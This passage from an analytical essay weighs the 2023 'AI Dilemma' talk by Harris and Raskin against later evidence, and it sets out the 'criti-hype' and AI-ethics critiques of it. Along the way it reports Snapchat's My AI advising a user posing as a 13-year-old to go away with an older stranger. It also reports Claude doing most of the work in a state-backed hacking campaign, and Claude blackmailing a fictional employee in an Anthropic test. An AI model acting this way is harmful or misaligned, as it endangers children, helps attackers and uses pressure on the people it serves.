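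Harris did not name a study. The closest match is a February 2023 paper by Kevin Jablonka, Philippe Schwaller and colleagues, *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?* They found that GPT-3 could equal or beat specialised systems at predicting the properties of molecules and materials, especially when there was little training data. But they had first trained GPT-3 further on chemistry questions and answers. If this was Harris's source, chemists had trained the model in their subject, it was not ChatGPT, and the tasks did not involve telling the public how to make weapons.

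The claim reached a much larger audience on 26 March, when US senator Chris Murphy posted that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" and had decided to do so. Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who had checked the extinction figure, replied that every sentence of his description was incorrect. Murphy said he had been using shorthand.

The shorthand shifts responsibility away from developers, who choose the text a model learns from and run the training. A model trained on a lot of chemistry text can answer chemistry questions without having decided to study chemistry. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports that Mitchell made the same objection to Friedman's claim that AI had taught itself new languages. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt described a similar case in which Google said one of its models had picked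 up Bengali without being trained on it, but Bengali turned out to be in the training data.

Harris would have been right to say that a general model can learn dangerous chemistry even though nobody set out to build a chemistry assistant. OpenAI took that possibility seriously enough to have chemists test GPT-4 before its release, and it described the testing in a document published five days after the talk. But Harris gave no evidence for the much stronger claim that ChatGPT enabled its users to make a weapon. A model can produce text about a dangerous task without giving an untrained person the means to carry it out.

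### China's chatbots

Harris's statement that China was not releasing large language models to its own public was broadly right in early March 2023. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, and when the search company Baidu unveiled a rival, Ernie Bot, a week after the talk, access was by invitation.

Within six months, China's rules for generative AI had taken effect, on 15 August 2023, and Baidu had opened Ernie Bot to the public, on 31 August. Harris had used the Chinese government's caution to argue that the United States could slow down without falling behind, so this part of his argument was soon out of date. Raskin's related point, that Chinese developers depended on openly released American models, is also weaker now. Rocca and colleagues, who work at Google, included China's Qwen and DeepSeek among the widely used open models they tested.

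### The predictions

| Prediction in the talk | Outcome | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "All content-based verification breaks" in 2023 | Faked voices and faces defeated some checks, but banks still accepted voiceprints in 2025 | Right direction, but too sweeping and too soon |
| 2024 is "the last human election" | Studies found little sign that AI changed results in 2024 | Unsupported so far |
| AI gets close to 100% on a competition mathematics test in 2023 | About 84% by the end of 2023 and 95% in September 2024 | Early by about a year |
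| Models find and exploit software flaws | AI systems found unknown flaws by 2024 and did most of the work in a hacking campaign in 2025 | Held up |
| Chatbots compete for intimacy, including with children | Companion chatbots became common among teenagers, and lawsuits and official inquiries followed | Largely held up |

Raskin used "content-based verification" to mean trusting that someone is who they appear to be because of how they look or sound. He based his warning on a system that could copy a voice from three seconds of audio, which fits VALL-E, a system Microsoft had described in January 2023 but not released. The kind of fraud he feared did occur. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. But institutions kept relying on voices and faces. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam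 Altman, warned that some banks still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. This continued reliance supports Raskin's complaint that institutions were unprepared, but it contradicts his prediction of when they would have to stop trusting such evidence.

### Elections and persuasion

Raskin's prediction that 2024 would be the last human election is harder to judge because he meant that whoever had the most computing power would win the elections after that. The first presidential election that can test this is in 2028. He said it would happen through AI that writes and tests political messages across the whole population, and through bots that build relationships with voters over the following six years to persuade them.

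There was little sign of this in 2024. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, though it cautioned that data were scarce. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political uses of AI-generated media in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that people could have made content similar to the deceptive examples cheaply without AI. However, these studies mostly covered public fakes and would have missed private conversations between bots and voters.

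In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in Nature that, in experiments, talking to a chatbot moved some voters' views of candidates by several points on a 100-point scale. The participants had agreed to talk to an AI, which most voters may not do. Raskin had also predicted that a system he called AlphaPersuade, trained by playing persuasion games against itself, would become more persuasive than any known human. He called this "completely possible with today's technology" but cited no experiment. The later findings make his concern more plausible but do not show that anyone could have built such a system in 2023.

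### Mathematics and software

Raskin correctly said that forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 professional forecasters expected AI to score 52% on a test of competition problems by 2025, but Google's Minerva scored 50% in June 2022. Raskin then said that AI would probably reach 100% in 2023. The best published result that year was about 84%, from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to check its work. OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% on a sample of the same problems in September 2024. Raskin was wrong about the year, but much closer than the forecasters he was criticising.

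Raskin described pasting part of an email server's code into GPT and asking it to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it. He said the program worked. He did not say whether the flaw was already public, so the example was weak evidence that the model could discover new ones. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI system Big Sleep had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. A year later Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did most of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

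### Snapchat and the race for intimacy

On the day of the talk, Raskin tested Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, by posing as a 13-year-old. It encouraged the child to go away with a much older stranger and, when he mentioned sex, gave advice on making the occasion special. It also recommended waiting until ready and practising safe sex, but its replies did not identify the situation as an adult abusing a child. Raskin later said the chatbot had been "persuaded into grooming a child", which was inaccurate because the adult in his scenario was doing the grooming.

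A single conversation can show that Snapchat had released My AI with a serious gap in its safeguards, but not how often the chatbot failed. A Washington Post columnist posing as a teenager got similarly unsuitable replies later that month. Harris exaggerated My AI's immediate reach by citing Snapchat's 100 million users under 25, since only paying subscribers had it at the time. Snapchat opened it to everyone in April.

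The wider prediction has held up well. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, and about half used one regularly. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. That September, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information on companion chatbots from seven companies, including Snap. Parents sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personalities, over their children's suicides. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 and agreed to settle several of the lawsuits in January 2026.

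Raskin overstated one point when he said that the chatbot with the "primary intimate relationship" in a person's life would win. OpenAI and academic economists classified a large sample of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and found that only about 2% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. People mostly asked for practical advice, information and help with writing. Still, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 2% is a large number of messages, and the study excluded users under 18.

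## Do the warnings promote the industry they criticise?

Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) described critics who repeat promoters' claims of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with risks. He included academics who win grants to study the dangers of each new technology. The essay appeared in February 2021, two years before the talk, and criticised Harris over *The Social Dilemma*.

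In that film, Harris said that two billion people would have thoughts they didn't intend to have because of designers' decisions. Vinsel objected that Harris gave no evidence that designers could do this on purpose, as Weiss-Blatt recounts in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. A company that sells advertising would like its customers to believe it can control people's thoughts this way. Weiss-Blatt quotes the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who asked what could appeal more to an advertiser than "a machine that can persuade anyone of anything".

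Critics began applying the word to AI warnings in 2023. Weiss-Blatt used it in April to criticise the talk. In June, Vinsel was the guest on an episode of VICE's *CYBER* (2023) called "Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all". In a news report reposted by Quotes Journal (2023), he said that technology bubbles produce excitement and fear but are "bad information environments". He was harsher about the New York Times essay, blaming it on "two of the worst thinkers on new technologies", apparently meaning Harris and Harari.

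Applied to AI, the accusation has four steps:

1. The critic accepts a company's account of what its product can do.
2. The critic presents those powers as a danger.
3. The audience comes away thinking the product is more powerful than it is.
4. The company gains customers, investors or influence, or the public pays less attention to harm the product already does.

When Harris and Raskin warn that AI is powerful enough to cause serious harm, they agree with the companies building it that it is powerful. That is a fault only if AI is less powerful than both groups think, so the criticism depends on whether the warnings are accurate.

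### What the talk took from the companies

Harris and Raskin relied heavily on the industry for their account of AI. Much of the work they cited on emergent abilities was by Google researchers, and Microsoft built the voice-copying system. According to the Center for Humane Technology, warnings from industry insiders prompted the talk.

Defenders of the talk can fairly point out that insiders see new systems before anyone else, and that these insiders were warning that their own employers were moving too fast. The insiders were right that a large jump was coming. But people who spend their careers building AI tend to believe in it, so their warnings may reflect some of the industry's optimism about what its products can do.

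The talk's most exaggerated claims did not come from the industry's marketing. OpenAI was not advertising that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry and could help 100 million people make a weapon. Harris went beyond the company's claims, which is worse than repeating them but not quite what Vinsel described. The warnings about voice cloning and software flaws were closer to the truth, and agreeing with a company about a real capability is not the same as promoting the company.

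### The case from AI ethics

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Their best-known criticism of AI alarm targeted *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that cited their paper. The letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

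The attack is still relevant to Harris and Raskin because both signed the letter. OODA Loop, a technology news site, put Harris's name in its headline and listed Raskin among the signatories. The letter went further than the talk, in which Harris had ruled out a halt to research.

The four researchers agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Part of their statement, which Axbom (2023) reproduced, has little to do with the talk because it is about the Future of Life Institute's longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

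Their strongest argument concerns who is responsible. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Scientific American that August, Alex Hanna and Bender gave examples of harms including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. Nobody needs a forecast to establish these harms, and victims can identify the company or public body responsible, though they often have little power to make it stop. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

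Kapoor and Narayanan made a related objection in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs were serious risks, but argued that the letter focused on the speculative version of each.

*Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) makes this case against Senator Bernie Sanders, who had held a panel on AI as an existential threat. The guest, policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, said that people who discuss nuclear weapons never suppose that the bombs make the decisions, whereas people who fear superintelligence blame an imagined machine and overlook those who build it and profit from it. Bender added that arms treaties are promises by governments about their own conduct, while an AI treaty would have to control private companies. Harris also used the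 nuclear comparison, so Bender's objection applies to him. It is not decisive, because in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals that private companies made.

Maréchal's criticism applies more to the talk's language than to its argument. Phrases such as "taught themselves" and "Gollem-class AIs" obscure the engineers' role. But the talk was mainly about a race between companies, and it called for accountability through testing and liability.

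The talk dwelt on scams, cloned voices and children's chatbots, which is the usual reply to the charge that it ignored present harms. But these mostly harm people who use new products or whom criminals deceive with them. Hanna and Bender were writing about people whom the police, landlords, hospitals and employers judge with automated systems. Harris did mention AI bias, along with jobs and transparency, as something people already worried about. He then told the audience that a bigger monster stood behind those worries, and the ethics writers object to that ranking.

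### Does alarm distract people from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, registering their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

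This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which fear of extinction replaces other fears. It is weaker evidence about the talk, because reading a few headlines is different from watching two persuasive speakers for an hour. Survey respondents can also easily worry about two things at once, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this reservation, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

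Bender and Hanna complained that the US Senate had devoted one of its nine AI Insight Forums, held in 2023, entirely to existential risk. People worried about extinction did get a hearing, but it is hard to establish that this displaced other subjects. Eight forums were left for those, and nobody knows what senators would have discussed in the remaining one instead.

### Moral panic

A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the threat, usually encouraged by campaigners and the press. Weiss-Blatt accused Harris and Raskin of starting one about AI using the methods of The Social Dilemma. In her Techdirt article on the talk, she argued that both the film and the talk credit a technology with godlike power over people, portray it as a monster and treat it as the sole cause of complicated social problems. Her criticism about causes is strong, because the talk offered little evidence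 about social media.

Some of her other evidence is poor. To show that the monsters' final goal may be extinction, she quotes the talk's line about an AI that learns to fish and goes on to "fish all the fish to extinction". The line is a joke about a system that pursues a narrow goal too well, and it refers to fish, not humans. She also accuses the talk of distracting people from "actual issues", including deepfakes and cybersecurity, but Harris and Raskin spent a good part of the talk on both.

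Other critics shared her dislike of the pair's style. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* compared them to "science populists", the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan's term for storytellers who build sensational tales around scientific facts. The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right* mocked the prediction about the last human election, but also criticised President Biden's AI advisory panel as stacked with industry representatives. Its author evidently distrusted both the alarm and the companies.

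Steven Levy's WIRED column *How to Start an AI Panic* was more sympathetic than the Daily Beast's description of it as "scathing" suggests. Levy had seen an early version of the presentation in New York, and his column came out on 10 March 2023, the day after the San Francisco talk. He found the pair one-sided and compared The Social Dilemma to Reefer Madness, a 1930s film that wildly exaggerated the dangers of cannabis. But he thought many of their points were valid, including that nobody fully understood how chatbots produce their answers. He suspected that they used the extinction figure to frighten the audience into supporting safeguards, and he took their real warning to be about misuse and reckless release.

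Levy's main objection was that the speakers left out how AI might help people. One slide showed researchers using AI and brain scans to work out what a person was looking at. Harris and Raskin presented this as a threat to privacy, but Levy pointed out that it might also help people with severe paralysis communicate. He wrote elsewhere that it was "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse".

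Two weeks later, Harris, Raskin and Harari accepted in a New York Times essay that AI could help to defeat cancer and find new medicines, but argued that this would not matter if society's foundations collapsed. Harris put it more starkly on Glenn Beck's show that year, saying he would have refused an AI cure for his mother, who had died of cancer, if it meant human extinction a year later. Weiss-Blatt took this as an argument against looking to AI for cancer treatment, but Harris was refusing only a cure that led to extinction. Still, his example gives little help in weighing a real benefit against an uncertain risk, because decisions about AI are rarely a choice between one cure and the end of the world.

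### Can exaggeration be justified?

A campaigner may have to simplify when the public has barely heard of a problem. In March 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and only 14% had used it. Few listeners would have sat through an explanation of how scoring rules affect emergent abilities. But Harris and Raskin's first audiences were executives, funders and journalists, who could have handled more detail. Harris could also have simplified without error by saying that many AI researchers see a serious risk of catastrophe, which is shorter than the extinction figure and easier to defend.

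There is a better defence for raising extinction at all. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An editor who thinks extinction improbable must therefore show that it is improbable enough to ignore. Price's principle gives Harris a reason to discuss extinction even on weak evidence, but it doesn't excuse overstating that evidence.

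### Who profits?

Weiss-Blatt's argument that fear helps sell AI is mainly about Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has often said his own technology might be dangerous. She quotes Brian Merchant, then a Los Angeles Times columnist, who argued that customers are not put off by a company selling "fearsome power". This is plausible, but she offers no figures showing that alarm brought OpenAI customers or investors. ChatGPT was already very popular when Harris and Raskin gave the talk, so OpenAI had little need for the publicity.

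OpenAI gained from talk of danger in one clear way, though it made the safety argument itself. When it released GPT-4, it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons for not disclosing how the model worked. This secrecy made it harder for outsiders to check what the model could do, which is how a bubble becomes the bad information environment that Vinsel described.

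Harris and Raskin's requests would have cost AI companies money, since testing delays products and liability is expensive. The industry's behaviour suggests that a company can welcome critics' warnings and still oppose the laws those critics want. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, which committed them to nothing specific. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take safety precautions and exposed them to lawsuits.

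Raskin's proposed rules on customer checks and leaked models, however, would be hardest on companies and academics who share models openly, and could protect firms like OpenAI that keep theirs private. That protection would help part of the industry more concretely than the free publicity from the warnings.

The Center for Humane Technology has also worked directly against AI companies. It advised the legal team of Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. This work is hard to reconcile with the claim that the organisation promotes the industry, and it concerns a harm that had already happened.

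Weiss-Blatt also accuses Harris of selling the alarm itself, which she calls "Panic-as-a-Business". Her best evidence is a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. The grant is a good reason not to treat Harris as a neutral observer. But it came from the organisation behind the pause letter, so it ties him to the campaign to slow AI companies down.

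### The AI Doc

Harris reached a new audience in March 2026 through The AI Doc, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Weiss-Blatt (2026) writes in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that its producers decided to make a film about AI after watching the talk. She says the film places Harris between people who expect catastrophe and people who want faster progress, gradually adopts his view, and ends with his call to action. Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped the film would do for AI what The Social Dilemma had done for social media.

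Reviewers praised the film's range and its access to the heads of AI companies, but many thought Roher had been too gentle with them and his other guests. One reviewer, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, said the first half was like "an overlong advertisement for the technology" because the most extreme predictions, hopeful and fearful, went almost unchallenged. Vinsel had made much the same complaint five years earlier, but this reviewer blamed the interviewer more than the guests. The directors included the ethics critique, as Bender and Gebru also appear in the film.

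One exchange repeats an error from the talk. Roher asks about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional employee, and whether anyone had taught it to do that. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher whom Weiss-Blatt links to Harris's Center, replies that it learned to do so on its own. Weiss-Blatt objects that Anthropic's researchers had put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got that result. The experiment can still show something about how the model behaves under pressure, but a viewer who hears only Ladish's answer will not know that the researchers set up the situation.
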